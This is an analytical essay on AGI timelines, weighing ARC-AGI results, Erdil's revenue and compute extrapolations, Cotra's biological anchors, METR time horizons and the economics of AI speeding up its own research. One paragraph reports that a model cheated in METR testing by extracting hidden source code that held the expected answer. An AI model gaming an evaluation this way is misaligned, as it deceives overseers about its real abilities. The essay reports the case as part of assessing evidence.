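Critics dispute what the 99.9% means. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the many reports that compared it with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. Because the adapter only helps the model keep what it has already worked out, the gap is better explained by Astra's trouble retaining the unfamiliar rules it learns than by the software solving the tasks. This weakness is close to the one Sutton describes.

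ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. So within a single game, Astra learns about as efficiently as people do. But Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra had far more of it than any person. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that the next version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas.

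### How long does a new idea take?

The method claim supports a wait of more than 25 years only if finding the missing ideas and turning them into a working system will take decades. Results on ARC-AGI give little support to that premise. Systems reached high scores about five years after the release of version 1, 20 months after version 2 and, with the adapter, less than six months after version 3. However, developers can work most effectively on gaps that can be measured, so gaps that nobody yet knows how to measure may last longer.

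The table shows roughly how long some important ideas in AI took to reach a landmark use.

| Idea | First described | Landmark use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks | 1970 | AlexNet image recognition, 2012 | 42 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 |
| LSTM, a network with a form of memory | 1997 | Google Translate, 2016 | 19 |
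| Diffusion models, which generate images | 2015 | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 7 |
| Transformer, the design behind large language models | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, 2024 | 2 |

The older ideas had to wait for faster chips and larger datasets, which are already available for a new idea today. But the table exaggerates the speed-up, because it includes recent ideas only if they succeeded quickly. It leaves out any idea from 2017 that will first matter in 2040. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from the 1986 paper that made it popular would cut backpropagation's wait from 42 years to 26.

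These intervals also leave out the time before anyone has the idea. Suppose researchers must find the missing ideas one after another, take ten years on average to find each, and then need seven more years to build AGI. For AGI to arrive within 25 years, they must find all the ideas in the first 18. If the yearly chance of finding the next idea is constant, the number they find in 18 years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.8. The chance of AGI within 25 years is then 83% if one idea is missing, 54% if two are, 27% if three are and 4% if five are.

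On these assumptions, the moderate form of the forecast requires three missing ideas and the strong form requires about five. If researchers could look for three ideas at the same time, the chance of finding all three in time would be 58% instead of 27%, and any help from AI would raise it further. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, but the critics don't seem to expect a long series of discoveries. LeCun's predicted dates are far too early for that, and Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation.

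The unsolved problem of continual learning is the best evidence for a long wait. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can abruptly lose what it knew when it learns something new. Thirty-seven years later, developers still mostly avoid the problem by freezing their models. Laplace's rule, applied to 37 years without a solution, gives about a 40% chance (25/63) of finding one in the next 25 years. That would support the moderate form if AGI needs continual learning.

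But good notes and regular retraining might be an adequate substitute. Faisal reports that the winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 contest gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. This worked on games that take people about ten minutes, but a job that lasts for years would be a much harder test.

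## Which trends point to decades, and which to years?

Counting the missing ideas gives a date only if one also guesses how fast researchers will find them. Many forecasters extend a trend until it reaches some threshold, and the date they get depends mostly on the trend they choose. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over, so Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, asked which trend to use. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy would put full automation of remote work a century or more away. When he extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue, he got seven to eight years with no slowdown and decades with a moderate one. Extending trends in test scores gives even earlier dates than extending Nvidia's revenue.

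As of late 2026, the trends in money and computing power that Erdil used point to the 2030s or 2040s, and the trends in test scores point to around 2030. Each would have to slow sharply to stay below its threshold until 2051. Some slowdown is likely, because spending on chips can't keep doubling every year for another decade.

### Nvidia's revenue and the world's wages

Erdil considers Nvidia's revenue the best trend to extend, because the company reports it every quarter and sells chips to AI laboratories, large technology companies and other data centre owners. He assumes that AI will be doing all remote work by about the time this revenue equals the wages people worldwide earn for work they could do remotely. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of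 world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

| Growth of Nvidia's revenue | Time from April 2025 to $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Keeps doubling about once a year | 7 to 8 years |
| Growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | Decades |
| Rises by the same amount each quarter | About 250 years |

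The last row extends the trend since early 2023, when annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. Erdil thought this much too pessimistic and preferred the middle row. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. Suppose revenue needed seven more doublings and the first took a year. All seven would then take

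1 + 1.43 + 1.43^2 + … + 1.43^6 ≈ 26 years,

which ends in 2051. Erdil's own median, about 20 years, is somewhat earlier. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice more since 2000.

Nvidia's growth has not slowed yet. Revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 106% in a year, according to Nvidia (2026), and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, up 103%, according to its next results. Annualised revenue rose by about $235 billion over the last twelve months, nearly three times as much as on the linear trend. It is now $463 billion, which is 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032. If Erdil's slowdown starts now, it will reach that level in about 2041 or 2047, depending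 on whether the next doubling takes a year or 1.43 years.

The slowdown may be about to start. dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, and WAM's *Nvidia posts quarterly revenue of $115 billion, beating expectations* (2026) reports that it expects growth of 75% next year. A fall in growth from 103% to 75% in roughly the time revenue takes to double would nearly match Erdil's 30%. But the company has raised its growth forecast, which was previously 70%.

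The AI laboratories' revenue has grown faster than Nvidia's. The totals from Epoch AI and Todd imply that the laboratories' revenue roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. That pace probably won't last, but the growth weakens the suspicion that companies were buying chips for products few people would pay for.

The $20 trillion threshold is harder to defend than the growth rates. If AI could do all remote work for a tenth of what people charge, Nvidia's revenue might be only $2 trillion at that point, which is about two doublings away. Its revenue could also be much higher than the value of the work, since companies buy chips years before they earn anything from them. Erdil therefore needs a reason to think that AI will cost about as much as the people it replaces.

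### How much computation would the work take?

Erdil takes 20 years as a reasonable default for when AI's work will overtake human work in economic importance. He reasons that AI will at first need at least as much inference compute (computation to run a trained system) as the brains of the people who now do the work. If the price of computation keeps falling at its present rate, he calculates, in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 a second. He assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so eight billion brains do about 8 × 10^24. Data centres would therefore have about ten times the computing power of humanity.

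At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, as much as four million brains. To reach 10^26 in 20 years, that total would have to grow by about 66% a year. At that rate the chips would match all human brains around 2040, five years before Erdil's date. If computing power doubled every year, that would happen around the end of 2035. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the past year and newer chips do more for each dollar, so doubling looks closer to the recent pace.

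The date depends nearly as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power as on the growth rate, and nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten. If a brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the chips would match humanity in about 2049 with growth of 66% a year, or in 2042 with yearly doubling.

Erdil expects computers' speed advantage over people to keep shrinking as AI takes on the tasks people are best at. He is answering the common objection that once a computer can do a task at all, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than a person. He cites Moravec's paradox, that many tasks are easy for people but hard for machines because evolution has had so long to adapt our brains to them. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, which our brains did not evolve to do, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten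 times faster at open-ended online research.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers fit this. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. It also puts the agents' work at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If both numbers describe the same typical researcher, an agent costs about $420 for eight hours, or $53 an hour, which is in the range of a professional's wage. The agents may still be a bargain, because when they succeed, they usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

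Erdil also calculated that AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) or equivalent. That is close to world output per person, and the figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release, even though models had improved enormously. The laboratories' recent jump in revenue may have raised it, but confirming that would require a count of the chips in use.

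### An older estimate from the brain

The best-known forecast built on such comparisons is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, whereas Erdil later estimated how much it would take to run enough of them. Her lowest estimate, 10^24 operations, was based on a human childhood, at 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds. Her highest, about 10^41, was based on the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems. Her estimates for neural networks of roughly the brain's size fell between these. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow, and worked out the chance that someone could afford the training by each year.

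Her median year was about 2050, roughly the end of the 25-year window. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, because she had come to think that AI would be transformative once it could automate AI research, which is an easier target, and because deep learning had kept improving as developers enlarged their models.

Developers have since passed the lowest comparison, the amount of computation in a human childhood. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, some twenty times that amount, and GPT-4 was not transformative. A childhood's worth of computation was therefore not enough with the methods of 2023. This is little evidence about the higher comparisons, which are so far apart that the forecasting model could support almost any date. Forecasters have since turned to trends in what AI systems can do.

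### METR's time horizons

The trend they cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each AI system the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for how its success falls as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

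P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the system itself may finish them in twenty minutes.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). On METR's larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. Many later estimates are around four months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be at most 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model at the time of her forecast had a horizon of about five hours, and that one released weeks later reached about 12. By March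 she thought her forecast was much too low.

These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour result was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR now warns that its original tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level AI reached in spring 2026.

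A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. If the length of task AI can complete half the time doubles every four months, it would reach a working year by about the middle of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it would do so by spring 2030. For AI to stay below that level until 2051, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about three and a half years.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

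### Epoch's index and the AI Futures forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. According to the iXBT report, Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Fourteen points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months, in line with METR's recent trend.

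The index alone can't tell us when AGI will arrive, because no score on it corresponds to AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Progress at Anthropic may be speeding up. METR sent researchers there for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed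 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge the finding well.

The report strongly influenced forecasters who already expected AGI soon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's horizons, which the project called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who earlier in the year expected full automation of coding in 2028, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but asked for far more and better evidence.

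Even some people who worry about a very early arrival think these changes went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half, and asks why a few points on Anthropic's graph should have changed anyone's forecast so much. The AI Futures dates have moved later once and earlier twice in about a year, so the exact year is unreliable, though all the dates were well before 2051. These forecasts also depend on AI speeding up its own development, which Erdil doubts. Extrapolating the horizons at a constant rate does not require any such speedup.

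### Half right, on tidy tasks

METR's time horizons probably exaggerate what AI can do, as skeptics argue. But because the horizons double every few months, correcting for even a very large exaggeration delays the projected date of transformative AI by only a few years.

| Factor by which the horizon is too long | Delay if it doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
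| 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 41 | 21 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |

Even if a worker who fails half the time is useless, requiring much higher reliability may not add many years to a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. If the 50% and 99% horizons both double every four months, AI will reach any given task length at 99% reliability about two years after it does so at 50%. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels, but can't measure the 99% horizon without many more tasks.

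A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. METR says that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result. It also says its human completion times are like those of a new employee or a contractor. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, perhaps ten times sooner. Other fields show similar exponential trends, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

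In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the extrapolations with figures AI companies have published about their own work. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour. Extrapolations from the Epoch index give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He recognises that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, so his main argument is that the real figures are growing much more slowly.

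His claim is the one that could change the forecast from years to decades, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. One can fit METR's curve to these results by treating every task in the first group as 2.8 hours long and every task in the second as 5.7 hours long.

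| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, AI is improving nearly as fast on real research as on METR's tests, although its level is far lower. At 80% success, it has barely improved, which supports Naam. If both rates continue, AI would have even odds of completing a year-long task by late 2030 but wouldn't reach 80% reliability on such a task until about 2047.

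The slower rate is very uncertain. It relies on extending the curve down to tasks far shorter than those in the data, and if agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the doubling time would be under eight months. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents different work as the agents improved. If people hand over harder tasks as soon as agents can do the easy ones, success rates will understate progress. Even so, these measurements of real work give skeptics better evidence than any benchmark does. Success rates also vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

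Cheating has also made recent results harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts (METR, 2026). This is a good reason to ignore the model's score, but AI had already reached the 16-hour ceiling before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if cheating inflated a horizon tenfold, the trend would be off by little more than a year, unless models cheat more with each release and so make growth look faster.

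### When the inputs stop growing

All these trends depend on developers using more computation each year, which can't go on indefinitely. Nvidia's annualised revenue is a little under 0.5% of world output. If it doubled every year, it would pass $20 trillion, up to a fifth of today's world output, in a little over five years and exceed all of today's output in about eight. Unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster by then, growth in spending must slow by the early 2030s.

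Power and chip factories could impose a limit sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI identified them as the tightest constraints but expected that developers could train models with about 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign in its assessment of Anthropic that shortages of algorithms, computation or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times.

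Ord raised a subtler problem in his 2025 essays. Companies had recently made large gains by spending far more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer. They could multiply this spending quickly because it started as a small part of the total. Once it is a large part, multiplying it again means multiplying the whole budget. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which more spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress should slow when spending slows.

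Suppose the computation behind the leading models has been growing fourfold each year, but spending now stops growing, so that computation grows only by the 35% a year that cheaper chips allow. If progress slowed in proportion, doubling times would become ln 4 / ln 1.35, or about 4.6, times as long. METR's horizon would then double about every 18 months instead of every four months, and would still reach a working year around 2037.

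The same slowdown would have a larger effect on the 50% horizon for the work OpenAI measures, which would double every 23 months and reach a working year in about 2045.

| Trend | Threshold | Recent pace | Pace that reaches the threshold only in 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $20 trillion a year | 103% a year | 16% a year |
| Computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips | All human brains, at 10^15 operations a second each | 66% a year in Erdil's projection | 34% a year |
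| METR's 50% horizon | 2,000 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 43 months |
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | 2,000 hours | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 30 months |
| Epoch's index | None known | 14 points a year | Cannot be calculated |

Revenue growth of less than 16% a year would not be strange over so long a period. Internet revenue grew by about 11% a year between 2000 and 2025, and at that rate from now on, Nvidia's revenue would be under $6 trillion in 2051. But the internet's slowdown came after ten years of doubling, while AI's would have to start almost at once. Even two more years of doubling would bring Nvidia's revenue to nearly $1.9 trillion, and growth would then have to stay below about 11% a year until 2051.

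## Could AI that does AI research turn decades into years?

Anyone who extends the trends in METR's time horizons or Nvidia's revenue assumes that progress will continue at roughly its past pace, but people did nearly all the research for most of that period. If AI takes over the research, progress could be faster than these trends. Someone who thinks transformative AI is more than 25 years away must therefore believe either that AI won't take over much of AI research in that time or that progress won't speed up much if it does.

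Even a modest speed-up matters. If AGI is 50 years away at the old pace, doubling the pace and holding it there would bring it to 25 years. Forecasts of AGI within a few years often rest on the stronger assumption that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### How the loop would work

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine would design still better ones and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts this argument.

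The modern version of the argument is about software. AI systems help find better algorithms, which need less computation to reach the same ability. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these find further improvements. No step requires a new chip, so nobody has to wait for a factory or a power station. The result would be a software-only acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up rapidly with little growth in the stock of chips.

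People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase for anything from help with coding to a runaway process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more narrowly whether progress would keep getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and show that Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, even if AI can do all the research.

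### More than one doubling for each doubling

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

The exponent *λ* is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* is larger if new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which increases as software improves only if *λ* is greater than *β*.

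The ratio *λ*/*β* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call it *r* in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how much *r* matters, assuming that *λ* is 1, the stock of chips is constant and the first doubling takes a year.

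| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | Fewer than 5 doublings in 25 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 10 doublings in 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 25 doublings in 25 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | No limit to growth within 8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | No limit to growth within 3.5 years |

Growth can't continue without limit, so *r* would eventually have to fall in the last two rows. A short period with *r* above 1 could still compress many years of progress into a few.

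Researchers also need experiments, which use chips. If thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling the thinking without adding experiments raises effective research by only 41%, and *r* has to be above 2 for progress to speed up. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers achieve nothing once experiments run short. Better software might ease the shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments, but only if small experiments are informative enough.

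Some historical evidence supports the skeptics. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar findings that progress in AI software would slow if the research staff stayed the same size. For progress to accelerate, AI would therefore have to add to that staff. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months. But companies were hiring researchers and buying chips very quickly in those years, so the fall doesn't show that *r* is above 1.

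### Why Erdil expects it to fizzle

Erdil's forecast of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work holds only if software-only acceleration doesn't come first. He doubts that AI research is much easier to automate than other remote work, because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and thinking about results. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that, as of late November 2026, people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. But AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job, so his objection is a stronger reason to think full automation might come late than to rule out an earlier speed-up.

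He also expects experiments and data to run short if thinking is the only input that grows. Linch, who is very worried about the loop, accepts a version of this point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), writing that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

Erdil's least familiar objection is that many important software improvements work only at large scale. Researchers would have to run big experiments to discover them, so software progress would slow if computing power stopped growing. A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible illustrates the problem. Contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, The Decoder reports, and METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve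 on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. Even if AI soon beats people at this contest, the improvements it finds might not help with the largest models.

Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong". In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He thinks such a speedup has about a 50% chance of happening if his arguments fail, so he must give them roughly a 20% chance of failing. Three months at that speed would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, which might or might not be enough for transformative AI.

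### What the companies have measured

The companies' own figures show AI taking on research work very quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But "leads" means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that on Anthropic's graph AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none autonomously. Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the figures that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and that the research will perhaps be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the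 first quarter were.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. According to Naam, OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. He argues that fully autonomous research would require AI to string together a great many such tasks over weeks or months. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

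These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise a lot without speeding up progress much. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that if other work had taken half of everyone's time and remained a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or people now write a lot of code they once wouldn't have thought worth the time.

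METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the loop itself. It found that the company's index of AI ability has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it alone would produce a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR's estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, or other developers may tune their models more closely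 to benchmarks.

Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company may not speed up as much as its employees do. If the polls were right, it would have taken more than three and a half doublings of individual productivity to double the pace of progress once. Linch infers from the general gap between productivity and progress that AI must already be speeding up research work by far more than double. A skeptic could take the same gap as evidence that extra research effort yields little.

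Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, since it was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio, who mentions the sale, also says METR has close ties to the industry. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's removal of most of the key evidence is a bigger problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

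Anthropic, however, had been more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

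The speed-up surprised even people who follow AI closely. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. In September 2026, a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others cited tentative extrapolations that AI could automate such projects by mid-2028.

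### Nine percent, where fifteen would be enough

A company's progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power kept growing while METR measured the company's progress, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed with a fixed supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that an acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 each year, while a 15% gain would multiply it by seven. They conclude that AI progress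 is not yet self-sustaining but that the gain per point has been rising.

Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop. He estimates it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates are uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also warns that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

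Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), no such systematic reporting exists. The most telling evidence would come from a laboratory that kept its computing power for experiments constant while running many more AI researchers. Erdil's main objections would be wrong if the laboratory's progress kept getting faster and the improvements worked on its largest models, but would look much stronger if progress soon slowed.

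AI could also pass such a test without becoming transformative. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that affect the economy. AI that repeatedly improved its own ability to optimise AI training might do little for medicine or management.

### Why a weak loop may not stay weak

If AI does a fraction *f* of research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the speed-up comes as AI takes over the last tenth of the work, so a measurement made when AI does half of it is little help in predicting how fast AI research would go when AI does nearly all of it.

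The skeptics' argument depends on AI being unable to speed up some part of research. By the same formula, if waiting for experiments takes up 20% of research time and AI can't shorten it, research can never go more than five times as fast. People can be a bottleneck too. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become one at Anthropic.

However, experiments need not stay scarce over 25 years. If computing power for experiments grew by just 20% a year, it would be 95 times as large by 2051. So the argument that software progress can't accelerate on a constant stock of chips is much stronger evidence against a sudden leap in the next few years than against a large speed-up by mid-century. Erdil himself finds it quite plausible that AI will eventually speed up its own progress through the whole economy, which would supply more chips and data, but he expects this only after AI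 has automated much of that economy.

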